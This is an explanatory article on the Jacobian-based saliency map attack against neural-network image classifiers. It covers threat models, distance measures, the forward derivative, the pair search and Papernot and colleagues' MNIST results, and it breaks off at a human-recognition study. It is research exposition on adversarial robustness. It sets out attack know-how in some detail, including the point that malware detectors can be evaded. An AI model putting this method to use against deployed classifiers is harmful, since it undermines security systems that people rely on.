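# Saliency-Map Attacks on Neural Networks and the Threat Models Behind Robustness Claims

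## Classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is a method for making a neural network misclassify an input by changing a small number of the input's features, such as a few dozen pixels of an image. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced it. The attacker must know the network's weights, and uses them to calculate how strongly each feature affects each possible answer.

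Researchers use attacks like this one to show that a network is vulnerable. They have also taken an attack's failure as evidence that a defence works, but that inference has often been wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that most papers proposing defences soon turn out to be wrong. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that human vision is still far more robust than neural networks, despite ten years of research on the problem. What an attack's success or failure shows about a network depends on what the attacker knows and can change.

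### From features to class scores

A classifier takes an input, represented as a list of numbers called features, and returns one label from a fixed set. The features of a greyscale image are usually pixel intensities between 0 and 1, while those of a document might be keyword counts.

A feedforward neural network computes in layers, with no loops. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A training algorithm runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error with a cost function (also called a loss), and repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases in the direction that lowers it. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, and the network is a function from features to class scores.

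The network first computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

Fⱼ = exp(Zⱼ) / (exp(Z₁) + exp(Z₂) + … + exp(Zₙ))

Here Zⱼ is the logit of class j, Fⱼ is the probability the network assigns to that class, and n is the number of classes. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

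A network with two inputs, two classes and no hidden layers keeps the arithmetic short. Suppose that

Z₁ = 4x₁ + x₂ and Z₂ = x₁ + 3x₂.

For the input (0.6, 0.5) the logits are 2.9 and 2.1. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, so the label is class 1.

A partial derivative is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes and the other inputs are held fixed. The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Papernot and colleagues call the Jacobian of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs the forward derivative. The Jacobians of the small network's logits and probabilities at (0.6, 0.5) are as follows.

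| Output | Derivative for x₁ | Derivative for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Z₁ | 4 | 1 |
| Logit Z₂ | 1 | 3 |
| Probability F₁ | 0.64 | −0.43 |
| Probability F₂ | −0.64 | 0.43 |

The bottom right entry predicts that raising x₂ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.043 to the probability of class 2. The true increase is 0.044. The prediction is less accurate over a longer step. If x₂ rises to 1, the derivative predicts an increase of 0.21, but the true increase is 0.24.

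The two halves of the table differ even in sign. Raising x₁ raises both logits, but it lowers the probability of class 2, because the logit of class 1 climbs faster. With two classes the relation is

∂F₂/∂xᵢ = F₁F₂ (∂Z₂/∂xᵢ − ∂Z₁/∂xᵢ).

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives in each column add up to 0, which need not be true of the logit derivatives. When the network is nearly certain, the product F₁F₂ is close to 0, and so is every derivative of the probabilities. At F₁ = 0.999, the product is about 0.001, while the logit derivatives are still 4, 1, 1 and 3.

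### The image datasets

Most experiments in this field use three collections of images. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Each image is greyscale and has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 features. Most pixels are close to either 0 (no ink) or 1 (ink).

CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, but its images are small colour photographs. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, divides them into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels. Each image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 features. ImageNet is much larger, and its standard classification task has 1,000 classes. Networks for ImageNet commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 features.

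### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it, although a person would still give it the original label. For inputs that people do not judge by eye, the correct label depends on what the input does, so a malicious program must still be malicious after the change.

Papernot and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Given an input x and a target class t, find the change δ that

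minimises ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) = t,

where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the change. The altered features must also stay in their valid range, which for pixels is 0 to 1. Because a neural network is a non-linear and non-convex function, solving this exactly is hard, and practical attacks settle for approximations. An attack that succeeds by changing 30 pixels therefore proves that 30 are enough. Fewer might have done.

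A targeted attack aims for a chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. In the two-class network above they are the same, but on MNIST an untargeted attacker can take whichever of the nine wrong digits is easiest to reach. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore report targeted attacks separately for random, easiest and hardest targets. The choice of target can matter a good deal. If a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest-target attack needs no change on the other 20% of inputs, which it already misclassifies.

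Papernot and colleagues identify further goals, such as merely lowering the network's confidence. They also distinguish between attacks that start with a real input and those that build an image from nothing, such as a noise pattern that a network labels a television. Such a pattern has no original answer to preserve, so it is not an adversarial example in the sense used here.

### Measuring the size of a change

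The attacker's problem is incomplete until somebody says how to measure δ. Three distances are in common use:

- The L0 distance is the number of features that differ, however large each difference is.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
- The L∞ distance (L-infinity) is the largest single difference.

In the small network, lowering x₁ by 0.17 and raising x₂ by 0.17 changes the label to class 2. The L0 distance of this change is 2, its L2 distance is √(0.17² + 0.17²) = 0.24 and its L∞ distance is 0.17. Raising x₂ alone by 0.42 also changes the label. The table compares these two changes, then two ways of altering an MNIST image.

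| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network: x₁ down 0.17, x₂ up 0.17 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Small network: x₂ up 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MNIST: 10 pixels switched from 0 to 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 1 |
| MNIST: all 784 pixels shifted by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Of the two attacks on the small network, the one that raises x₂ alone made the smaller change by L0, and the one that moves both inputs made the smaller change by the other two distances. The two MNIST changes are about the same size by L2, yet one leaves a few bright specks and the other a faint haze over the whole image. Carlini and Wagner point out that no distance perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. For colour images, L0 can count either pixels or individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours has changed.

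### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and what changes the attacker can make. Targeted and untargeted attacks differ in the attacker's goal. Threat models often set a numerical limit on changes, such as at most k changed pixels, but this kind of limit is not always appropriate. For example, someone disguising malware may be able to change much of the program as long as it still works, and has no reason to make harmless programs look dangerous.

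Knowledge has its own vocabulary:

- White-box: the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights.
- Grey-box: the attacker knows part of it.
- Black-box: the attacker knows only what the model returns when queried.

Researchers define these terms differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the training data in white-box knowledge and classes an attacker who has the weights but not the data as grey-box. JSMA needs no training data, so it is a grey-box attack by that definition. Carlini and Wagner, like most of the field, would call full access to the architecture and weights white-box. The terms are now also used for large language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a grey-box attacker who has the architecture but not the parameter values.

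Carlini and colleagues insist that researchers state a threat model even when security is not their motive. Without a limit on the attacker, the claim that a network is "robust" is either impossible to test or trivially false, since the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. With a limit, researchers can measure robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that a network classifies correctly both without and under a given attack. Salvatore and colleagues describe a standard CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% against an attacker who may shift every colour value by up to 8/255. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Readers also cannot directly compare figures from different threat models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the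 physical world, gives the same warning about attack success rates.

### Attacks before 2015

The idea of evading classifiers is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004 studies of spam filters with linear scoring rules. In 2013, two independent lines of work began using gradients to evade classifiers.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper posted online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked support vector machines (classifiers that place a boundary between two classes with as wide a margin as possible) and small neural networks, including detectors of malicious PDF files. The features were keyword counts. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Against a linear support vector machine, five to ten additions were almost always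 enough. The neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their output was nearly flat far from the boundary between the classes, which left the attack without a gradient to follow. The attack worked far better when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files, which showed that some of the networks' apparent robustness had come from a weakness in the original attack.

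Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen label, and approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method. With changes that are hard to see, they made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, label a range of photographs "ostrich". On MNIST, they reduced one small network's accuracy to zero with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (an L2 distance of about 1.6). Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused that network no errors, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Some of the altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for.

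Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation. Take a linear score, a weighted sum of n features whose weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every feature by a small amount ε, each in the direction that its weight favours, shifts the score by εmn. With 784 features, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 7.84, although no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of its range. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and built the fast gradient sign method on that idea:

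δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The method takes a single step with an L∞ budget of ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it produced error rates of 99.9% on a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% on a stronger network.

Neither L-BFGS nor the fast gradient sign method limits how many pixels change, and both typically alter most of the image slightly. Papernot and colleagues instead changed a few features by a large amount. They also differentiated the network's outputs rather than its cost, and presented this as much more powerful than the earlier use of gradients, though the two are mathematically closer than that suggests. With the usual cost, −log F, where F is the network's output for the correct class, the gradient of the cost is the correct class's row of the Jacobian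 divided by −F. The full Jacobian adds the rows for all the other classes, so an attacker can check, feature by feature, whether a change would raise the output for the target class and lower the outputs for the others.

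## How the saliency-map attack chooses what to change

In JSMA, the attacker calculates the Jacobian, or forward derivative, which measures how each feature affects each class score. The attacker uses only the Jacobian to rank the features by how much a change would favour the target class, then changes the highest-ranked ones and repeats the calculation on the altered input.

### The forward derivative

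Anyone who knows the weights can work out the forward derivative one layer at a time. Let H₀ be the input and Hₖ the list of outputs of layer k. Unit p of layer k has weights Wₖₚ, a bias bₖₚ and a non-linear function f. Its output is

Hₖₚ = f(zₖₚ), with zₖₚ = Wₖₚ · Hₖ₋₁ + bₖₚ

The dot stands for a weighted sum: multiply each output of the previous layer by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose that one feature, xᵢ, changes slightly while the others stay fixed. In the first layer, z₁ₚ changes at a rate equal to the weight wₚᵢ that connects xᵢ to unit p. By the chain rule, the unit's output changes at that rate times the slope of f:

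∂H₁ₚ/∂xᵢ = f′(z₁ₚ) × wₚᵢ

A unit in the second layer receives all these changes at once. It weights them, adds them up and multiplies the total by its own slope. The same rule holds for every later layer:

∂Hₖₚ/∂xᵢ = f′(zₖₚ) × (Wₖₚ · ∂Hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ)

At the last layer, the rule gives the derivative of every logit with respect to xᵢ. Logits are weighted sums with no activation function applied, so the slope factor there is 1. These derivatives form one column of the Jacobian, and repeating the calculation for each other feature gives the remaining columns.

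Papernot and colleagues write the step to the final outputs in the same form, which is correct when each output depends only on its own weighted sum. A softmax output depends on all the logits, so its derivative is

∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ = Fₜ × (∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ Fⱼ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the classes, including t.

The method needs a network without loops, whose units have differentiable functions. Training by gradient descent already requires the second condition.

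The forward derivative uses the chain rule, as training does, but it differentiates the network's outputs with respect to its inputs rather than the loss with respect to the weights.

Papernot and colleagues propagate derivatives forwards through the network, whereas training propagates them backwards. Both directions produce the same Jacobian, so the choice affects only the computation and memory required. Each forward pass fills one column, as *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains, so the full Jacobian takes one pass per input. Each backward pass fills one row, so the backward direction takes one pass per output. On MNIST, that means 784 forward passes or 10 backward passes. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) concludes that the backward direction is better when inputs far outnumber outputs, though it needs more memory for intermediate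 results.

### A network that computes AND

Papernot and colleagues illustrate the forward derivative with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output. They trained it on 1,000 examples of the logical AND function, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. They calculated the correct answer for fractional inputs by rounding each input to the nearest whole number, so the AND of 0.8 and 0.6 is 1, and the AND of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.

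All three units use the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped function whose slope equals its output times one minus its output. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of the hidden units, and v₁ and v₂ the weights that connect them to the final unit. The chain rule then gives

∂F/∂x₂ = F(1 − F) × [v₁ h₁(1 − h₁) w₁₂ + v₂ h₂(1 − h₂) w₂₂]

At the input (1, 0.37), the output is 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. Raising the second input by 0.06, to 0.43, produces an adversarial example. The output becomes 0.95, which rounds to 1, but the correct answer is still 0 because 0.43 also rounds down.

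The output rises by 14 units per unit of x₂ on average over this step, but the slope varies a lot. The factor F(1 − F) is 0.10 at the start, peaks at 0.25 when the output passes 0.5, and falls to 0.05 by the end. If the part in square brackets stays constant, the derivative at the starting point is about 8. Extrapolating from that derivative would give a rise of 0.49, but the true rise is 0.84.

Near the corner (1, 0) the derivative is small. Papernot and colleagues infer that adversarial examples are harder to find there than near (1, 0.4), and that the attacker should concentrate on features with large derivatives. This holds if the attacker wants to make small changes. But an attacker who limits only the number of features changed can raise x₂ from 0 to 0.43, reaching the same adversarial example at an L0 distance of 1. The derivative at (1, 0) is a poor guide to the effect of such a large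 change. JSMA makes large changes like this, often across a pixel's whole range, but chooses them using derivatives that describe the network only near the current input.

### Scoring a single feature

Two numbers describe how useful feature i is to an attacker whose target is class t:

- Tᵢ, the target derivative, is the rate at which the target's score rises as xᵢ rises.
- Oᵢ is the sum of the same rates for all the other classes.

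Papernot and colleagues combine them into an adversarial saliency map, a list with one score per feature. The map for raising features is

S(i) = 0 if Tᵢ < 0 or Oᵢ > 0, and otherwise S(i) = Tᵢ × |Oᵢ|

A feature gets a positive score only if raising it would raise the target's score and lower the combined score of the other classes. A second map finds features to lower, and simply reverses the signs:

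S(i) = 0 if Tᵢ > 0 or Oᵢ < 0, and otherwise S(i) = |Tᵢ| × Oᵢ

On MNIST, raising a pixel adds ink and lowering one removes it. Papernot and colleagues found that removing ink succeeded less often.

Four features with made-up derivatives show how strict the conditions are.

| Feature | Target derivative T | Sum for other classes O | Score for raising it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
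| 2 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

Only feature 3 qualifies. Feature 1 has by far the largest target derivative, but it scores 0 because raising it would also slightly raise the other classes' outputs. Raising feature 2 would greatly lower the other classes' outputs, but it scores 0 because the target's output would also fall slightly. The map for lowering features gives 0 for all four.

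The attacker can fill in such a table with two backward passes, however many classes there are, without computing the whole Jacobian. One pass from the target's score gives every T, and another from the sum of the other scores gives every O.

### Saliency maps that explain a network

Papernot and colleagues took the idea of a saliency map from research on explaining networks. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to show which parts of a photograph lead a network to its answer. They calculated the derivative of one class's score with respect to every pixel, took the absolute values and displayed the result as an image. For colour photographs, they used the largest of each pixel's three channel values. Computing the map takes one backward pass.

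Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, although they had not trained the network on object positions. Their error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The maps thus gave useful information about where an object was.

An explanatory map and an adversarial map can rank features very differently, even when they are computed from the same derivatives. For the target class in the table above, the explanatory map would have the values 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, making feature 1 the most important, while the adversarial map gives that feature 0. The explanatory map ignores the direction of each feature's effect and its consequences for other classes, both of which an attacker has to consider. It is also usually computed for the class the network has predicted, while the attacker is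 interested in a class it has not predicted.

An adversarial saliency map can look like an explanation of how the network recognises a digit. Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on a blank image, once for each digit, to check that their maps picked out relevant pixels. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the added pixels formed a recognisable digit. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with stronger attacks, and none of their results was recognisable. Since the network also assigns the target label to patterns that look nothing like the digit, the visible shapes in the earlier experiment are weak evidence of which features that label requires.

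Explanatory maps also change when developers train a network to resist attacks. In adversarial training, the algorithm attacks the network as it learns and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Several groups have noticed that networks trained this way have sparser saliency maps, in which a few pixels have large values and most are close to 0. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation.

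If a model's score is linear, an attacker who can change every feature by up to ε can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training against this attacker therefore acts as a penalty on that sum, called an L1 penalty. Statisticians have long used L1 penalties to push most of a model's weights to 0. For a non-linear network, the derivatives with respect to the input replace the weights, and the penalty applies to their average over the data.

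Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. It holds in the limit as the data and the number of hidden units grow and the attack budget shrinks. The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual procedure only for particular loss functions. In experiments with much deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found that training with a larger L∞ budget gave sparser derivatives. Training against L2 attacks did not have this effect, which supports their explanation.

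A network with a sparse map can still be vulnerable to attacks on a few pixels. For example, suppose one linear score has 100 weights of 0.1 and another has 5 weights of 2. The absolute weights of each add up to 10, so an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.1 can shift either score by 1. An attacker who switches five pixels from 0 to 1 can shift the first score by 0.5 and the second by 10. Lunk and colleagues measured robustness with an L∞ attack, so their results don't show which of these effects would matter more against JSMA.

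### Searching over pairs

Papernot and colleagues found that few pixels satisfied both conditions on their own. They therefore scored pairs, so that one pixel could make up for a small flaw in the other. For pixels p and r, let

α = Tₚ + Tᵣ and β = Oₚ + Oᵣ

The pair qualifies if α is positive and β is negative, and its score is α × |β|. The four features in the example form six pairs.

| Pair | α | β | Score |
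|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.18 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.04 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The best pair is features 1 and 2, although only feature 3 qualifies alone. Changing feature 1 raises the target class's score, and changing feature 2 lowers the other classes' scores.

Multiplying α by |β| favours pairs that raise the target and lower the other classes by similar amounts. Changing features 1 and 2 would widen the gap between the target and the sum of the other classes by 1.1 per unit of change, and so would changing features 2 and 3. But the first pair scores 0.30 and the second 0.18, because the second does little to raise the target. A feature that only raises the target or only lowers the other classes scores close to 0, however strong that effect is, although Papernot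 and colleagues describe a high score as a sign that a feature will raise the target, lower the other classes significantly, or both. They note that other formulas are possible and that the choice can strongly affect how many features the attack has to change.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs. Checking each pair takes two additions and a multiplication, without running the network again, so a computer can check them all quickly. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second for each adversarial example, and building the saliency maps took most of that time. Groups of three would be more flexible still, but 784 pixels form about 80 million of them.

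On larger images, searching even pairs of values takes a lot of computation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and about 4.7 million pairs. The ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 299 × 299 images with three colours per pixel, or 268,203 values and about 36 billion pairs. They could not run JSMA on this network. When they removed the pair search to save time, the attack's success rate fell dramatically.

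Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, likewise found that searching over pairs gave better results than choosing single features, although each step took more computation. Running time also depended heavily on the implementation. On a graphics processor, attacking 1,000 MNIST images took 66 minutes when they processed the images one at a time and about 4 minutes when they processed them together.

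### The complete attack

Before starting, the attacker chooses a target class, a step size θ (theta) and a distortion limit, which is the largest percentage of pixels that the attack may change. The search domain is the set of pixels still available to change, and at first it contains every pixel. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate T and O for every pixel of the current image.
2. Score all the pairs in the search domain and pick the highest.
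3. Add θ to both pixels, without letting either leave the range from 0 to 1.
4. Remove a chosen pixel from the search domain if it has reached 0 or 1.
5. Run the network on the new image and check its label.

The attack succeeds and stops when the network assigns the target class to the image. It fails if it reaches the step limit or empties the search domain first. Each step changes two pixels, so a distortion limit of U% allows 784 × U / 200 steps on MNIST, rounded down. Papernot and colleagues used a limit of 14.5% in their main experiments, which allows 56 steps and at most 112 changed pixels. An attack that uses all 56 steps scores about 15 million pixel pairs.

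There may also be pixels left but no pair that qualifies. Papernot and colleagues do not list this among their stopping rules, but Wiyatno and Xu's version of the algorithm, in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018), explicitly stops when this happens.

The original procedure's search domain also initially includes pixels that are already at 1, because the attack checks a pixel's value only after choosing it. Raising such a pixel changes nothing and wastes half a step. Combey and colleagues exclude these pixels from the start. One of their variants also multiplies each derivative by how much the pixel can still rise, so a pixel at 0.95 counts for much less than an equally influential pixel at 0.

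Papernot and colleagues set θ to 1, which takes a chosen pixel straight to its maximum and so removes it from the search domain. With θ = 0.1, the attack can choose the same pixel several times and recalculates the derivatives after each small change. Papernot and colleagues found that smaller steps made the attack change more pixels, and they wanted to keep the L0 distance small.

Wiyatno and Xu measured this trade-off with a variant that accepts any wrong class and decides at each step whether to raise or lower the chosen pair. On MNIST with θ = 1, the attack changed 14.9 pixels on average, with an L2 distance of 3.04. When they set θ to 0.1 and capped each pixel's total change at 0.5, the number of changed pixels rose to 31.5 and the L2 distance fell to 1.71. In general, an attacker who takes smaller steps makes a fainter change but alters more pixels.

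Papernot and colleagues describe the attack as a best-first search without backtracking. At each step it changes the pair of pixels that looks best at that moment, and it never tests whether a different first pair would have led to fewer changes. A pixel that seemed useful at the start may be unnecessary twenty steps later, but it stays changed and still counts towards the L0 distance. The last step may also change two pixels when one would have been enough.

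### Logits or probabilities

T and O can be derivatives of the logits or of the softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues write their formulas for the network's outputs, which in a classifier are probabilities, but in their experiments they used the logits, the ten values of the layer just before the softmax. They explain that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the saliency map less accurate. Carlini and Wagner named the logit version JSMA-Z and the probability version JSMA-F. The two can choose different pixels.

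Because probabilities always add up to 1, O = −T for every feature in JSMA-F. The two conditions in the saliency map become one, T ≥ 0, and the score T × |O| becomes T². The other classes therefore add no information, and the map ranks features by their target derivative, T.

The pair search is then unnecessary. If β = −α, the score of a pair is α², and the pair with the largest α always consists of the two features with the largest target derivatives. An attacker using JSMA-F can find that pair by ranking 784 numbers instead of scoring 306,936 pairs. Wiyatno and Xu write the map with probabilities and justify the pair search by saying that the sum over the other classes often rules out single features. This argument works for logits, but with probabilities the sum rules out only features with negative target derivatives, and the first condition already excludes those features.

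JSMA-F therefore needs only the gradient of the usual loss for the target class, which one backward pass computes for every feature. The gradient for each feature is −T/Fₜ, and Fₜ is the same for all features, so ranking features by T is the same as ranking them by how fast they lower this loss.

Logits have no fixed total, so a feature can raise or lower all of them. T and O therefore carry separate information, and the conditions and the pair search affect which features are chosen. However, some of that information is irrelevant to the label. In the small network with Z₁ = 4x₁ + x₂ and Z₂ = x₁ + 3x₂, raising x₂ from 0.5 to 0.92 changes the label from class 1 to class 2. With class 2 as the target, x₂ has T = 3 and O = 1, so it does not qualify, because raising it also raises the class 1 logit, though more slowly than the class 2 logit. Neither x₁ nor the pair qualifies either, and the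 map for lowering features is 0 everywhere. JSMA-Z therefore cannot take a step, whereas JSMA-F gives x₂ a score of 0.18 and raises it.

The result depends on how the network happens to express its scores. Subtracting 2.5x₁ + 2x₂ from both logits gives

Z₁ = 1.5x₁ − x₂ and Z₂ = −1.5x₁ + x₂

The difference between the logits is unchanged, so the new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every input. In the new network, x₂ has T = 1 and O = −1, and JSMA-Z raises it. Two networks with identical output probabilities can therefore have different adversarial saliency maps.

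JSMA-Z can also pick a feature that makes matters worse for the attacker. Combey and colleagues point out that its conditions do not guarantee a rise in the target's probability, and they use the derivative of the log-probability to show why:

∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ Fⱼ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

Here the sum runs over the classes other than t. Each class counts in proportion to its probability, whereas JSMA-Z counts all the other classes equally. Take an image to which the network gives these probabilities:

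| Class | Probability | Logit derivative for one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Current label | 0.90 | 5 |
| Target | 0.09 | 1 |
| A third class | 0.01 | −10 |

The pixel has T = 1 and O = 5 − 10 = −5, so it qualifies with a score of 5. But raising it changes the target's log-probability at a rate of 0.91 − 4.5 + 0.1 = −3.49, because it lowers the logit of a class that was already very unlikely and raises the current label's logit much faster than the target's. Combey and colleagues correct this by multiplying each non-target class's derivative by that class's probability before summing. The sum becomes 4.4, so the pixel no longer qualifies.

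## Counting changed features as the measure of an attack

Papernot and colleagues judged JSMA by how often it produced the target label and by its distortion, the L0 distance (the number of pixels changed) as a percentage of all pixels. Because the L0 distance does not measure how much each pixel changes, it suits some kinds of input much better than others.

### The 2015 experiments

The target was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading handwritten digits. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This network had two such layers, with 20 and 50 grids of 5 × 5 weights, and a pooling layer after each to shrink its output. They were followed by a hidden layer of 500 units and ten outputs. After training on MNIST, the network classified 99.41% of the test images correctly.

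In a first trial, Papernot and colleagues took one image of each digit and set no limit on the number of changed pixels. For every image, the attack could get the network to assign any of the nine wrong labels, whether it added or removed ink.

The main experiment used 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets. Each image was attacked nine times, once for each wrong digit, for a total of 270,000 attempts. With full steps of 1 and a limit of 14.5% of the pixels, the attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Including failures, the average was 4.44%. Success rates on the three sets differed by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the attack worked about as well on new images as on the training images.

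Papernot and colleagues picked the 14.5% limit after finding that higher limits hardly raised the success rate. Later attacks have succeeded by changing fewer than 32 pixels.

When the attack removed ink instead, only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts succeeded, and the successful ones changed 3.62% of the pixels on average. This lower average leaves out the third of attempts that failed, which were probably the harder ones, so it doesn't show that removing ink requires fewer changes. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink succeeds less often because it takes away information the network needs to classify the image at all. Another, simpler reason may be that most of a digit image is blank, so the attacker has far fewer pixels to lower than to raise.

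They also tried an early form of adversarial training. They added 18,000 adversarial images to the training set, trained a new network and attacked it 9,000 times. JSMA still usually succeeded, but its success rate fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%, which would raise 32 changed pixels to about 44.

### Which digits are hard to change

The success rate depended on both the original digit and the target. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy.

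Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks to find out why some pairs of digits were harder than others. Hard pairs needed more changed pixels before the image lost its original label, but about the same number after that to reach the target. The researchers connect this with the network's greater confidence about some digits. That could explain why some digits are hard to start from, but not why 1 and 7 are hard to reach from almost any other digit. The attack could only add ink, which probably matters here. A 1 has very little ink, so it is easy to turn into another digit by adding more, but hard to make from one.

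They wanted a single number for how hard it is to turn source digit s into target digit t, so that a defender could see which classes were most exposed. They called it hardness:

H(s,t) = ∫ ε(s,t,τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate and ε is the average distortion at that success rate. To estimate the integral, they ran the attack with nine distortion limits between 0.3% and 38.3%, making 9,000 attempts at each. Every limit gives one pair of values for τ and ε. Adding up the areas of the trapezoids between neighbouring points gives

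H(s,t) ≈ Σₖ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × (εₖ₊₁ + εₖ) / 2

The formula has a weakness, which two made-up digit pairs illustrate.

| Distortion limit | Pair A: success rate | Pair A: average distortion | Pair B: success rate | Pair B: average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Medium | 60% | 2% | 30% | 3% |
| High | 100% | 4% | 50% | 6% |

Pair A has a hardness of 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, and pair B has 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1.3. Pair B is harder to attack, but it gets the lower score because its success rate covers a shorter range. The measure works only if nearly every attempt succeeds at the highest limit. On MNIST that was probably close to true for most pairs.

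Calculating hardness also takes thousands of attacks, and it describes classes rather than individual images. Papernot and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, the adversarial distance, which a defender can calculate without attacking anything:

A(X,t) = 1 − (number of features with a positive score) / (total number of features)

The scores come from the first adversarial saliency map for image X and target t. A is low when many features qualify, because the attacker has plenty of choice, and close to 1 when hardly any do. In the earlier example with four features, only one qualified alone, so A would be 0.75. Papernot and colleagues counted pairs of features in their experiments, and four of the example's six pairs qualified, which gives 0.33.

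They averaged A over 1,000 images for each combination of source and target, and the averages followed a pattern similar to that of hardness. They then proposed the smallest A over all images and targets as a measure of a whole network's robustness. A defender could use A to identify vulnerable inputs in advance, but averages over classes are weak evidence that this works for single images.

A counts the features that qualify and ignores how strongly each one affects the result, so it does not measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It also inherits the defects of logit-based saliency maps. In the earlier two-input network, no feature qualified when class 2 was the target, so A is 1, the highest possible value, even though raising x₂ alone is enough to change the label. Rewriting the logits without changing any probability made x₂ qualify, which lowers A to 0.5. A defender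 who relied on this measure could therefore make a network look safer just by rewriting its logits.

### What people could still recognise

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to test whether people would still read the altered digits correctly. They showed participants original and altered digits and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

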